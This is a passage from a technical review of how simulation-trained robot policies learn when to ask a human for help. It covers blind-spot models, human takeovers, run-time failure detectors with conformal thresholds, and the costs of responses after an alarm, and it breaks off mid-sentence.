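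If the definition were applied literally, the car would ask almost everywhere, because one bad state is enough, however rare it is. Suppose that asking carries a penalty $c$, an unacceptable action carries a penalty $C$, and a fraction $p$ of the occasions that look like $o$ are bad. If the person always acts correctly, asking is worthwhile only when $pC>c$. If an ambulance is present on one occasion in 10,000, the penalty for a mistake would have to be more than 10,000 times the penalty for asking.

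The method is practical only if blind spots correlate with something the policy can observe, such as the size or colour of a vehicle. If one large white vehicle in 20 is an ambulance, asking for help near all of them is worthwhile when a mistake is more than 20 times as bad as asking. But the blind-spot model could then rely on whiteness as a spurious feature. In a town with yellow ambulances, the car would ask for help near white vans but not near ambulances.

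### From labels to a decision to ask

The labels come from an overseer who sees the true state of the world. With *corrections*, the policy acts, and when it chooses an unacceptable action, the overseer stops it and supplies another. With *demonstrations*, the overseer does the task while software records where the policy would have acted differently. A difference is weaker evidence than a correction, because two different actions can both be acceptable. With *reviewed demonstrations*, the overseer also judges whether the policy's action was acceptable wherever the two differed.

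All these labels are noisy, because each describes one real state, while the policy's observation may match many states. If the policy's action is wrong in a tenth of the states that match an observation, five randomly chosen ones will all be labeled "acceptable" 59% of the time.

To combine the labels, Ramakrishnan and colleagues use the Dawid-Skene algorithm, a method for estimating true answers from unreliable ones. For an observation with $n_1$ unacceptable and $n_0$ acceptable labels, the estimated odds of a blind spot are

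$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\left(\frac{\psi_b}{\psi_s}\right)^{n_1}\left(\frac{1-\psi_b}{1-\psi_s}\right)^{n_0}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of observations that are blind spots, $\psi_b$ is the chance that a label at a blind spot is "unacceptable", and $\psi_s$ is the same chance at a safe observation. Nobody knows these numbers in advance, so the algorithm first guesses from the average label for each observation, estimates the numbers from that guess, recalculates the odds, and repeats the last two steps until the results settle.

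Suppose the estimates are $\alpha=0.2$, $\psi_b=0.3$ and $\psi_s=0.05$. An observation with one unacceptable and three acceptable labels then has a 38% chance of being a blind spot, although a majority vote would classify it as safe. If the overseer judges the policy's actions directly, safe observations never receive an unacceptable label, so $\psi_s=0$ and one unacceptable label proves that the observation is a blind spot. In that case, an observation with four acceptable labels and no unacceptable ones still has a 6% chance of being a blind spot.

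A random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, then learns to predict blind spots in observations that the overseer never labelled. Because blind spots are rare, the method trains the forest on extra copies of them. This inflates the forest's risk estimates, so the method uses held-out data to choose the threshold above which the robot asks. At the chosen threshold, the share of observations flagged matches the estimated share of blind spots.

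Ramakrishnan and colleagues call this step calibration, but unlike calibration as defined earlier, it controls only how many observations the model flags, not whether the predicted risks are accurate. If the estimate of $\alpha$ is wrong, the threshold will be wrong too.

### Asking for help in FlappyBird

In FlappyBird, a policy steers a bird through gaps between pipes. Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained it in a version that rewarded flying high and swooping down to the gaps. They tested it in a version where some pipes were copper, and flying high near a copper pipe carried a 100-point penalty. The policy could not observe what the pipes were made of. The overseer was another program, trained in the version with copper pipes. A strict overseer accepted only the best action, while a lenient one also accepted actions that were not much worse.

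The table shows the average reward and the percentage of steps on which the policy asked the overseer what to do.

| Source of labels | Reward, strict overseer | Queries, strict | Reward, lenient overseer | Queries, lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, never asks | −319 | 0% | −316 | 0% |
| None, always asks | 12.7 | 100% | 12.7 | 100% |
| Corrections | −147 | 21% | −125 | 14% |
| Demonstrations | −198 | 20% | −186 | 23% |
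| Reviewed demonstrations | −151 | 25% | −373 | 5% |

With corrections from the lenient overseer, the policy requested help on 14% of steps and gained 58% of the reward that constant help would have added. Its requests were therefore well placed, but its score of −125 was still poor.

Reviewing the demonstrations made their labels more accurate. Surprisingly, with a lenient overseer, the resulting policy still did worse (−373) than one that never asked for help.

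When the overseer approaches a copper pipe, it flies the bird low from the start. The policy would have climbed, and the software records the difference. In the review, the lenient overseer accepts the climb because the bird still has time to descend, so the software marks the observation as safe. The overseer never flies high beside a copper pipe, so the demonstrations contain no examples of this. When the policy controls the bird, it doesn't hand over control at the start, climbs, and reaches a dangerous region for which the blind-spot model has no labels.

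Without the review, the software wrongly labels the early difference as a sign of danger. That label triggers a request for help, and the overseer tells the policy to fly low, so the policy never reaches the dangerous region.

The overseer's standard of acceptability contributes to this failure. It accepts an action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$Q^*(s,a^*)-Q^*(s,a)<\delta,$$

where $a^*$ is the best action, $\delta$ is the tolerance, and $Q^*$ is the expected reward if every later action is the best one. A climb is harmless if an expert takes over afterwards. It is dangerous if the same policy stays in control, because that policy won't descend in time. An overseer who judged each action by what this policy would do next could have rejected the climb.

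This explains why reviewing the demonstrations removed their benefit, but not why the reward fell 57 points below the reward for never asking. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give no measure of spread for these averages, so the extra loss may be due to chance.

### More accurate labels and worse decisions

In *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when the overseer or the simulator-trained policy is suboptimal. They used Catcher, a game in which a paddle moves along the bottom of the screen to meet falling fruit. In the altered version, the paddle should avoid bad fruit, but the policy can't tell it from good fruit. The suboptimal overseer chose at random among acceptable actions, and the suboptimal policy had trained for only a limited time. All the labels came from demonstrations.

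| Overseer | Simulator policy | Accuracy of combined labels | Reward | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Optimal | 48% | 44.9 | 28.8% |
| Optimal | Suboptimal | 39% | 53.9 | 51.2% |
| Suboptimal | Optimal | 93% | −9.7 | 15.4% |
| Suboptimal | Suboptimal | 94% | 17.7 | 9.0% |

A worse simulator policy made the agent more conservative. The policy's actions differed from the overseer's even where the simulator matched the altered game, so many safe observations never received an acceptable label. The algorithm then overestimated the share of blind spots and set a low threshold, and the agent asked for help on about half its steps. The reward rose partly because of this extra help, which the scoring did not penalize, and partly because an undertrained policy is less skilled at moving under bad fruit. Even without any queries, the undertrained policy scored better than the optimal policy.

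The suboptimal overseer's more varied behaviour made blind spots easier to distinguish, and the classifier's AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.96. (AUC is the chance that the classifier assigns a higher risk to a random blind spot than to a random safe observation.) But the algorithm underestimated how common blind spots were, so it set the threshold too high and the agent asked for help too rarely. When Ramakrishnan and colleagues supplied the true share of blind spots, the same data led to much higher reward than data from the optimal overseer.

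As in the earlier two-cue example, a score can rank situations well and still lead to bad handoffs if the threshold is wrong.

The paper also claims that performance improved further when both the overseer and the policy were suboptimal. The combined labels were more accurate in that case, but the reward of 17.7 was lower than when only the policy was suboptimal or when both were optimal.

Corrections also leave gaps in the training data, because a careful overseer steers the policy away before it reaches the worst states, and the blind-spot model gets no labels there. If the robot later starts a task near one of those states, the model has not learned to hand control to a person. Ramakrishnan and colleagues estimated how the game moves from one observation to the next, then copied each unacceptable label a few steps forward to the states the policy would probably have reached without the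 correction. This brought the reward closer to that of constant help in both games. Copying labels forward can also mark safe states as dangerous, which makes the robot somewhat more cautious.

### Ambulances and red trees

The overseers in those experiments had no blind spots. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) covers cases where the person can have them too. In a simulated highway task, the agent trains with cars and trucks but no ambulances. The person knows how to respond to ambulances but has demonstrated driving only on roads without trucks. The test roads contain both trucks and ambulances, so control should pass to the person near ambulances and to the agent near trucks.

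Here ambulances are a missing feature that the agent can perceive but its policy ignores, so the blind-spot model can still respond to them.

The two worlds also differed in tree color, which was irrelevant to driving. Trees were green in simulation and red in the other world. Ramakrishnan and colleagues tested a version of their method that used every available feature, including the trees, to predict blind spots, and it always gave the person control.

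All the examples of agent failure came from demonstrations, which had red trees. Every simulated scene had green trees and counted as safe for the agent. The blind-spot model therefore relied on tree colour, a spurious feature. Every test road had red trees, so the model never let the agent drive. The person had to drive near trucks too, and the reward was no better than if the person had driven alone.

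The full method removed the trees by looking at what the demonstrator responded to:

1. It fitted a logistic regression that predicted the demonstrator's actions from all the features, and kept those with non-zero weights.
2. It then tried removing each feature that the agent's policy did not already use. If the predictions stayed as accurate without the feature, the method discarded it.

The demonstrator changed lanes because of ambulances, so removing ambulance positions made the predictions worse. Tree colour doesn't affect how people steer, so the tree features didn't improve the predictions and dropped out. With enough demonstrations, the handoffs earned almost as much reward as an optimal rule learned from rewards in the test world.

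When the agent and the person chose different actions, the method used the remaining features to decide which of them was at fault. If the scene contained a feature that the person used and the agent ignored, the method recorded a blind spot for the agent. Otherwise, it treated the difference as the person's mistake. It also recorded a blind spot for the person wherever their predicted action scored much worse than the agent's in the simulator. Two classifiers then estimated the risk for each driver, and the agent drove if its risk was no higher than the person's.

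The method can remove an irrelevant difference because the demonstrations contain evidence, which the simulator lacks, about which features matter. That evidence depends on the demonstrations being varied. If they all took place on wet roads, wetness could not help predict the demonstrator's choice of action, and the method would discard it. No retained feature would then explain why the person drove more slowly than the agent, so the method would count caution on a wet road as human error. The method could also keep an irrelevant feature, such as red trees, if they grew mainly outside hospitals, where ambulances are common, and so helped predict the demonstrator's actions.

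The simulated warehouse had yellow floors only at crossings. A few corrections at real grey crossings could train a blind-spot model to hand control to a person there, but only if its input includes information about the crossing. The policy's internal representation may not be enough. The 2019 method gives the model features that the policy ignores.

These three papers demonstrate a mechanism but don't show how well it works on robots. In all of them, the "real world" was a modified version of the same simulated task, and programs that answered instantly and never got tired stood in for people. The features were hand-coded, with separate numbers for such things as the position of the nearest ambulance in each lane. A camera-based policy doesn't have a separate number for a feature like "red tree" that could simply be deleted.

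The amount of feedback may also be unrealistic. The 2020 results in the table above used 50,000 labels. At one label per second, a person would need almost 14 hours to provide them.

### Corrections on a real arm

In *TRANSIC*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had people oversee policies trained in simulation and installed on a real robot arm. The system predates current robot policies, but it directly tests human correction in sim-to-real transfer. The arm performed four steps of assembling a small table: pushing the tabletop into a corner, grasping a leg, inserting it and screwing it in. An operator watched each movement and could take over with a hand-held controller.

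The operator intervened with a probability of about 0.20 during data collection. Across all four tasks, the operator made 1,043 corrections in 227 attempts, or between three and six per attempt. Jiang and colleagues used these corrections to train a *residual policy*, which predicts how far the operator would move the robot from where the original policy took it. They also trained a gate that determines when to apply this adjustment.

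Without the corrections, the simulation-trained policies succeeded in 27 of 80 real trials. With the residual policy and the gate, they succeeded in 65. They succeeded in 66 when a person decided when to apply the adjustment, so the gate made this decision about as well as a person. The result doesn't show that the gate would be good at deciding when to call an operator, because it only controlled when to apply a learned adjustment. An unnecessary adjustment may do little harm, but an unnecessary call interrupts someone.

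The timing of the corrections varied by task. Jiang and colleagues argue that this makes it difficult to write fixed rules for when to intervene.

Jiang and colleagues' results provide little evidence about visual shortcuts. The policy's input was a point cloud without colour, cropped to the area around the robot, so a change of wall paint would not have appeared in it. The tests also left the background unchanged. They used five deliberately created differences between simulation and reality: noise in the point cloud, an inaccurate motor controller, a shorter gripper, a high-friction tabletop and a light bulb in place of the table leg. The system averaged 77% success across these tests, compared with 18% for the best rival method.

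### How people decide to take over

The earlier papers assumed that an overseer steps in exactly when the policy's action is unacceptable, and that the overseer's action is better. *Q-OIL* (2026) tested how real people behave. Eight participants familiar with remote control supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. They tended to step in when the robot's progress stalled. The person's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8–69.9% of corrections, according to a reference estimate of each action's value.

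A person may be right to stop the robot and then steer it badly, so a poor replacement action doesn't prove that the interruption was a mistake. But the rule that one unacceptable label proves a blind spot only works if no interruptions are mistaken. Suppose a supervisor wrongly interrupts on 5% of visits to safe observations. After 20 visits to each, about 64% of safe observations would have at least one unacceptable label, and the robot would treat those as blind spots.

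People who react to stalling may also miss the failures that matter most here. A car that ignores an ambulance keeps driving smoothly, so a supervisor who waits for signs of difficulty may intervene too late or not at all.

*Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (2026) addresses the delay by showing the supervisor a preview of the robot's planned motion, overlaid on the real workspace, so that the supervisor can take over before the error. The system saves the unexecuted plan and pairs it with the person's correction from the same starting point, so the policy can learn which of the two to prefer. These pairs do not show whether the robot's plan would have failed.

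Takeovers can also disturb the robot. *ROVE* (2026), a paper on humanoid robots, cites evidence that a mismatch at the moment of takeover can make a robotic hand jump abruptly and perform worse afterwards. Its method treats interventions as a mixture of good and bad examples.

### Predicting the next takeover

A robot that could predict when its supervisor would step in could ask for help at that moment. *When, Where, and What to Correct* (2026) tested two classifiers for this in ten new runs by the robot alone. The one trained on the moments just before each takeover activated in all ten runs, while the one trained on the moments when the person was in control, the more obvious choice, never activated.

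The reason is probably the same one that made the reviewed demonstrations less useful in FlappyBird. Once a person takes over, the robot enters states it rarely reaches alone, so labels from those states don't help it recognise its own mistakes.

The better classifier was still a weak predictor of takeovers. On a marker-insertion task, it predicted 17 of 36 takeovers that it had not seen in training. Its AUC was high, at 0.853, but precision is more informative here because only 3.7% of the moments in the data preceded a takeover. Averaged over possible thresholds, its precision was about 0.14, so roughly six of every seven alarms would have been false.

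In that system, an alarm triggers a small learned adjustment instead of a call to a person. The adjustment was active in 8.5% of time steps for marker insertion and 21.3% for cup stacking. A robot that used the same alarm to ask for help might interrupt someone about this often, but these figures are not human takeover rates.

*UniIntervene++* (2026) trains a second agent to decide when to intervene, what to do instead and when to return control. A person remains available as a backstop. This could reduce the operator's workload, but the second agent also learns from experience and could acquire blind spots of its own.

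People can take over less often as a robot learns from their corrections. *ARMADA* (2025) combines an automatic failure detector with human control. Over three rounds of evaluation, its intervention rate dropped by 23.3 percentage points, compared with 8.8 for Sirius, an earlier method. ARMADA needed more help than Sirius in the first round, so it had more room to improve. A falling intervention rate is an improvement only if the success rate does not fall too, because it can also mean that the detector or the operator is missing failures.

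None of the takeover rates given here comes from a test that changed only the background. ARMADA includes a towel-folding test in an unseen scene, but a new scene can differ in its table, lighting and camera view as well as its background. The experiment with red trees comes closest, but it used a simulated highway and a simulated person.

A direct test would have people supervise the same robot on the same task before and after someone repainted the wall. Extra takeovers would suggest that the paint had affected either the policy or the supervisor's trust in it, since people may take over more often when the scene looks unfamiliar. To tell these apart, the experimenter would also need unsupervised runs with each wall color.

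## Confidence scores, failure detectors and cautious action

The blind-spot models in the previous section learn from a person who shows them where the policy goes wrong. Many run-time monitors work without human help. They calculate a score from the robot's observations, its planned actions or the policy's internal representation, and raise an alarm when the score crosses a threshold. Spurious features can cause such a monitor to raise an alarm because a wall has a new colour, or to raise no alarm while the policy follows the wrong cue.

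### Four signals

One signal is disagreement within an ensemble. Suppose $M$ copies of a network estimate the probability of a collision as $p_1,\dots,p_M$, with mean $\bar p$. Their disagreement is

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\frac1M\sum_{i=1}^{M}(p_i-\bar p)^2}.$$

Disagreement among the copies tends to be large where the training data allowed them to differ and small where they all learned the same shortcut.

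A novelty score measures how unlike the training data an observation is. Random network distillation calculates one with two networks. The first, $g$, has random weights that never change, and the second, $f$, learns to reproduce the output of $g$ on familiar observations. The score is

$$s(o)=\lVert f(o)-g(o)\rVert.$$

Nothing has taught $f$ to match $g$ on unfamiliar observations, so a large difference suggests that $o$ is new.

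The third signal is the consistency of the policy's actions. Software can sample several actions for the same observation and measure how much they vary. Variance alone can mislead, because a robot may reasonably pass an obstacle on either side. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore sort the sampled actions into bins and calculate their entropy, which stays fairly low if the samples form a few tight groups. Another method, STAC, checks whether two successive plans are consistent over the period they both cover. It is part of Sentinel, a monitor described in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*.

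The fourth signal comes from a classifier that takes the policy's internal features as input. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) trained small neural networks as such classifiers, using successful and failed runs. Unlike the other three signals, this one requires examples of failure.

The table shows how each signal would probably respond to two changes in the warehouse. In the first, someone repaints a wall that the policy ignores, so the monitor should not raise an alarm. In the second, a crossing has a grey floor but the policy brakes only for yellow, so the monitor should raise one.

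| Signal | Repainted wall | Grey crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | Low if all copies ignore the wall | Low if all copies follow the floor colour |
| Novelty | High if the score includes wall colour | Low if grey floors and crossings both look familiar |
| Action consistency | No alarm, because the actions stay the same | No alarm if the policy confidently drives on |
| Feature classifier | Depends on the failures in its training data | Depends on the failures in its training data |

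Gu and colleagues compared the signals on simulated tasks that they had kept out of the detectors' training. The table gives the AUC in per cent, where 50 is no better than guessing. ($\pi_0$-FAST is a variant of $\pi_0$ that outputs its actions as a series of tokens.)

| Signal | OpenVLA, LIBERO | $\pi_0$-FAST, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, LIBERO | $\pi_0$, SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest probability of any action token | 54 | 69 | – | – |
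| Variation among ten sampled actions | 65 | 75 | 75 | 68 |
| Agreement between successive plans | – | 81 | 69 | 70 |
| Distance from stored features | 69 | 85 | 70 | 71 |
| Feature classifier | 73 | 80 | 73 | 85 |

The probability that a policy assigns to its next action predicted failure poorly. The classifier had the best average but was not the best for every policy. Sampling ten actions made $\pi_0$-FAST 2.2 times slower, whereas the classifier added less than a millisecond per step.

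### From a score to a threshold

A developer must decide how high the score can go before the robot reacts. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from a calibration set of successful runs. In its simplest form, it has three steps:

1. Record the highest score in each of $n$ successful runs and sort the results from lowest to highest.
2. Choose an acceptable false-alarm rate $\alpha$.
3. Use the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ as the threshold.

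The highest score from a new successful run under the same conditions is equally likely to rank anywhere among the $n+1$ scores, so the chance that it exceeds the threshold is at most $\alpha$. With 19 calibration runs and $\alpha=5\%$, the threshold is the highest of the 19 scores, and a new successful run has a one in 20 chance of exceeding it. With only ten runs, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is one in 11, or about 9%.

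Scores often rise and fall during a task, for example whenever the robot grasps something. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, therefore use a threshold that changes over time:

$$\eta_t=\mu_t+h_t,$$

where $\mu_t$ is the average calibration score at time $t$ and $h_t$ is a margin. They choose the margin so that a new successful run stays below the threshold throughout with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

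The guarantee no longer holds when deployment conditions differ from those used for calibration. New lighting might raise the score in every run, including successful ones, and the false-alarm rate could then be far above $\alpha$. A threshold calibrated in a simulator therefore has no guaranteed false-alarm rate on a real robot.

Even when the guarantee holds, it does not limit how many failures the detector misses. Suppose the alarm score in the earlier two-cue example is 100% minus the policy's confidence, so it is 0.1% when the relevant cue and the background agree and 8.3% when they disagree. The cues disagree in 10% of the policy's correct decisions in simulation. If the developer allows 5% false alarms, the threshold has to be at least 8.3%. No score exceeds that, so the detector never raises an alarm.

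At deployment, the robot is wrong half the time, but the alarm never goes off. The guarantee still holds because there are no false alarms.

### Slowing down and switching controllers

Two robots from 2017 show how a score can control behaviour. They are much simpler than current systems, but newer monitors still have the same problems.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) trained a robot to estimate the probability of a collision and the uncertainty of that estimate. A penalty that depended on this uncertainty made the robot move cautiously in unfamiliar places and faster where the uncertainty was low. They tested the method on a simulated quadrotor, a real quadrotor and a real radio-controlled car, and report that it reduced dangerous collisions during training.

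A simple cost of this kind for a robot moving at speed $v$ is

$$(\bar p+\lambda\sigma)v^2-bv,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight given to uncertainty and $b$ rewards speed. The best speed is $b/\left(2(\bar p+\lambda\sigma)\right)$. With $b=0.2$, $\lambda=1$ and a collision probability of 2%, the robot drives at 5 m/s if the ensemble members agree. If their disagreement $\sigma$ is 0.03, it slows to 2 m/s.

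Ramakrishnan and colleagues object that uncertainty estimates like these are misleading when the robot's representation lacks a relevant feature. If the robot can't tell an ambulance from a white van and has practised near many white vans, it will have $\sigma\approx0$ near the ambulance too, so it won't slow down. Adding ensemble members wouldn't help, because they would all receive the same representation.

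This objection is decisive when the policy does not represent the relevant feature, but weaker when the policy relies on a spurious one. A policy that brakes for yellow may still represent the crossing internally, and a separate classifier could then learn to use that information.

A monitor can also examine the camera image. In *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection* (2017), Richter and Roy used an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. When the reconstruction error was large, the robot treated the image as novel and switched from its learned collision predictor to a safe prior behaviour. In familiar kinds of environment, the learned predictor let the robot drive 50% faster than the safe baseline.

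An autoencoder might detect an ambulance that the policy cannot represent, but it might also react to a new poster. Römer and colleagues instead calculate novelty from the policy's own features. This should reduce alarms about details that the policy has learned to ignore, but the detector could again miss things that those features don't represent, such as the ambulance.

### How often current detectors are right

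The main tests of the detectors in this section used either policies trained by imitation and tested in the same setting, whether simulation or real robots, or large policies trained mostly on real data. These tests don't measure how well a detector works when a policy moves from simulation to a real robot.

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns a novelty score from successful runs alone. Its best-performing score uses a network that turns familiar observations into random noise, but tends to produce improbably large values for unfamiliar ones. The tests covered four simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill.

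FAIL-Detect's balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of failures and successes it classified correctly, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on real robots. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best of several scores. A balanced accuracy of 74% could mean that a detector catches 98% of failures but raises false alarms on 50% of successful runs, or that it catches 60% of failures with false alarms on 12% of successful runs. The best detection times were shorter than the average successful run. STAC usually took longer than that, which would often be too late for someone to intervene.

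FIPER, developed by Römer and colleagues, raises an alarm only when novelty and action entropy are both high over a short period. The table shows its results averaged over three simulated tasks and two real ones. Timing is the average time at which it detected a failure, as a share of the maximum episode length.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, most sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
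| Both signals, conformal band | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, constant conformal threshold | 93% | 57% | 20% |

The first rule had the best combination of accuracy and speed, but its threshold does not have the conformal guarantee. The rule's balanced accuracy also varied by task, from 66% for sorting blocks to 96% for pushing a chair.

The second rule is supposed to have the guarantee. Römer and colleagues tested it at target false-alarm rates from 1% to 10%, which average 5.5%, but the observed rate averaged 16%. This is probably in part because the tests included objects and starting positions absent from the calibration runs. They also used the same successful runs to train and calibrate the novelty detector, so the strict guarantee does not apply. Each real task had only ten such runs, too few to guarantee a rate below 9%.

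Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026), in *SAFECAST*, found a similar gap when they tested SAFE in altered scenes. They ran $\pi_0$ on LIBERO-Plus after training and calibrating the detector on ordinary LIBERO runs. SAFE caught essentially every failure at every threshold. With a target of 10% false alarms, its F1 score, which combines precision with the share of failures caught, was 0.807. If it caught every failure, its precision was

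$$\frac{F_1}{2-F_1}=\frac{0.807}{1.193}\approx68\%.$$

Since 35.7% of the runs failed, the false-alarm rate must have been about 27%. SAFECAST adds runs with distractor objects and reworded instructions to both training and calibration. By the same calculation, it reduces the false-alarm rate to about 13%, which is still above the target.

A perfect detection rate at every threshold is somewhat suspect, because failed simulated runs usually continue until time runs out, which gives their scores longer to cross the threshold. Römer and colleagues found that detectors adding up scores over a whole run can recognise failures mainly by the run's length. One version of SAFE also adds up its output over time, but another version that does not was almost as accurate. Rajaprakash and colleagues measured F1 and ROC-AUC, neither of which accounts for how early an alarm comes.

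The ROC-AUC figures in SAFECAST are not comparable with SAFE's either, because they measure the area under only the part of the curve that the tested thresholds cover. The rise from 0.44 to 0.51 for $\pi_0$ in simulation means only that SAFECAST's thresholds covered a wider range of false-alarm rates.

Results on a real arm were weaker. For $\pi_0$, SAFE averaged an F1 of 0.41 and SAFECAST 0.54, while an alarm that always went off would have scored 0.73. Such an alarm is useless, but the comparison shows that both detectors missed many failures. For $\pi_0$-FAST, SAFECAST scored 0.81, slightly above the constant alarm's 0.77.

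In another test, the detector was trained in simulation and calibrated with altered real scenes. Its F1 was 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated on a smaller set of real runs. Simulated failures may therefore help train a detector for a real robot. However, this detector still performed poorly, and the policy had learned from real demonstrations.

### Harmless changes and familiar-looking hazards

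None of the main results for FAIL-Detect, SAFE, FIPER or SAFECAST isolates the rate of false alarms caused by a new background. To measure it, an experimenter would have to change only the background and count the alarms in runs that still succeeded.

FAIL-Detect provides the closest test. Xu and colleagues gave a green towel to a robot that had learned to clean up spills with white and grey ones. The colour did not change the task, but the robot usually failed, so most alarms would have been correct. The other altered real scene combined a crumpled towel with an unfamiliar blue spatula. In these altered settings, detectors with thresholds calibrated under ordinary conditions sometimes flagged nearly every successful run.

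Xu and colleagues point out that many of those successes were slow or jerky and perhaps deserved an alarm. Recalibrating with successes from the new setting helped, but this is only possible after the robot has succeeded there several times, so the method is less useful on the first day in a new building.

FIPER's tests changed the shapes, sizes and positions of objects, all of which can affect the right action. On average, its scores were lower for successful runs in new conditions than for failures in familiar ones, so they could partly distinguish harmless novelty from danger. If a policy ignores a repainted wall, its actions should remain consistent and FIPER should raise no alarm, even if the wall looks new. But because FIPER requires both an unfamiliar scene and high action entropy, it can miss confident mistakes. A policy that drives smoothly over a grey crossing has low action entropy,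 so FIPER would not raise an alarm however unfamiliar the scene looked.

SAFE's main tests held out tasks instead of backgrounds. Rajaprakash and colleagues added red, blue and marble tabletops to SAFECAST's training runs, but they evaluated the detector on LIBERO-Plus, which mixes many kinds of change. The new textures helped less than distractor objects and reworded instructions. Combining all the extra variations generally produced a worse detector than using only distractors and reworded instructions.

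These studies also did not separately test changes that matter to the task but look familiar. Some of their examples suggest that a detector detects such a change only after it has caused a problem. FAIL-Detect's score jumped when a part slipped from the gripper and when a hammer fell as one arm passed it to the other. An alarm at that point may save the rest of the task, but an alarm raised after a car has failed to respond to an ambulance could come too late.

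In some of SAFE's examples, the policy missed an object but moved on to the placing step, and the classifier raised an alarm. This resembles the false completion described earlier. These examples suggest that a policy's features can reveal a mistake even when the policy continues as if it had succeeded, though the classifier may also have responded to other signs of failure.

A detector can also learn shortcuts. Xu and colleagues noticed that their learned scores sometimes relied mostly on simple state readings, such as whether the gripper was open, and less on the camera images. The false-completion experiments showed how misleading such readings can be.

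Other monitors use information that the policy might not use. Sentinel uses a vision-language model to judge whether the task is progressing, which could reveal a policy that consistently does the wrong thing. Römer and colleagues argue that such monitors are slow and react only after an error is visible. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) instead predicts how the proposed action will change a representation trained to separate success from failure. This could give an earlier warning if the representation includes the hazard.

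### How spurious correlation hides novelty

If a policy relies on the background, a familiar background can make an unfamiliar scene seem safe. Ming, Yin and Li demonstrated this with image classifiers in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022). In one experiment, they trained networks to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, varying how often each type appeared against its usual background. They then tested whether novelty detectors could flag birdless images of land or water as novel.

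The detectors performed worse when the correlation in the training data was stronger. A network that has learned to associate water with waterbirds can label an image of an empty lake "waterbird" with high confidence.

The two-cue example gives the same result. If the object, which is the relevant cue, is missing and only the background remains, an optimal learner's confidence equals the background's reliability in training. A background that was right 99% of the time gives 99% confidence, and one that was right 70% of the time gives 70%. A rule that triggers a request for help below 85% confidence would catch the problem only in the second case.

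Ming and colleagues used older networks that did not control robots. The newer robot studies in this section don't vary how well the background predicts the action in training, so they can't show how strong the effect is for current policies. They do provide evidence of the opposite error, where a detector reacts to too much novelty. In tests by Römer and colleagues, a simple method that measured distance from familiar features raised false alarms in 76% of successful runs.

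### Making caution the default

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably* that a network's predictions often move towards a constant as its inputs become less like the training data. This constant is usually close to the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input. That best prediction is the average target value in the training data for a network trained to minimise squared error, and the frequency of each class for a classifier.

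Their explanation involves the size of the internal features. Write the last layer as

$$y=Wh(x)+b,$$

where $h(x)$ is the representation of input $x$. Unfamiliar inputs tend to produce smaller features. As $h(x)$ shrinks towards zero, the output approaches the constant $b$. They observed the tendency in eight datasets and several kinds of network, but it is a tendency and not a guarantee.

The default output is not necessarily cautious. A warehouse robot that learned to predict speeds by imitating drivers who averaged 4 m/s might approach a very unfamiliar scene at 4 m/s. Kang and colleagues suggest designing the training objective so that the best constant choice is a safe one, and they showed that this made classifiers more likely to abstain on unfamiliar inputs.

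Suppose a robot predicts the reward for driving on, which is 1 on a clear floor and $-C$ at a crossing, while stopping always earns 0. If crossings make up 20% of the training scenes, the average reward for driving on is

$$0.8-0.2C.$$

With $C=10$, the average is $-1.2$, so a robot whose predictions drift towards the average will stop. With $C=3$, the average is $0.2$, so the robot will drive on. To make stopping the default, a developer can therefore increase the penalty or include more crossings in the training data.

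This would not help with the grey crossing, because a familiar-looking scene wouldn't push the prediction towards the default. A harmless but striking new background could push the prediction towards the default and make the robot stop needlessly.

Kang and colleagues did not test diffusion policies. A diffusion policy that ignored its observation completely could do no better than sample from all the actions in its training data. Its samples would then vary widely, which would fit FIPER's finding that failures often combine novel observations with high action entropy. But high entropy can have other causes, so this finding is only indirect support.

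SAFE reports another partly similar result. When policies failed at different tasks, their features often moved into the same region of feature space. But Gu and colleagues did not vary how unfamiliar the inputs were, so this does not show that the policies were drifting towards a default.

### Choosing what the robot does after an alarm

A robot can slow down, stop, ask a person, or switch to a fallback controller. If the current policy fails with probability $p$ and failure costs $C$, the expected cost of response $k$ is

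$$c_k+p\,r_kC,$$

where $c_k$ is the cost of the response itself and $r_k$ is the share of failures that it does not prevent.

Suppose the penalty is $C=100$ for a failure, 1 for slowing and 5 for asking for help. Slowing prevents half of all failures, and asking for help prevents 90%. Driving on is best when the failure probability $p$ is below 2%, slowing is best between 2% and 10%, and asking for help is best above 10%.

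If the robot drives on because it reports a risk of 1% when the true risk is 50%, its expected loss is 50, compared with 10 if it had asked. If it asks because it overestimates a 1% risk, its expected loss is 5.1 instead of 1. In this example a miss is about ten times as harmful as a false alarm, but false alarms may be far more frequent.

FIPER's results show how this affects the choice of threshold. If a policy failed in 100 of 1,000 runs, the sensitive threshold would catch 91 of the failures and raise 315 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be unnecessary. The conformal band would catch 72 failures and raise 144 false alarms. If every alarm does the same amount of harm and every failure caught is prevented, the sensitive threshold is better than the conformal band only when a missed failure does more than ten times as much harm as an alarm.

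The responses have different costs and risks:

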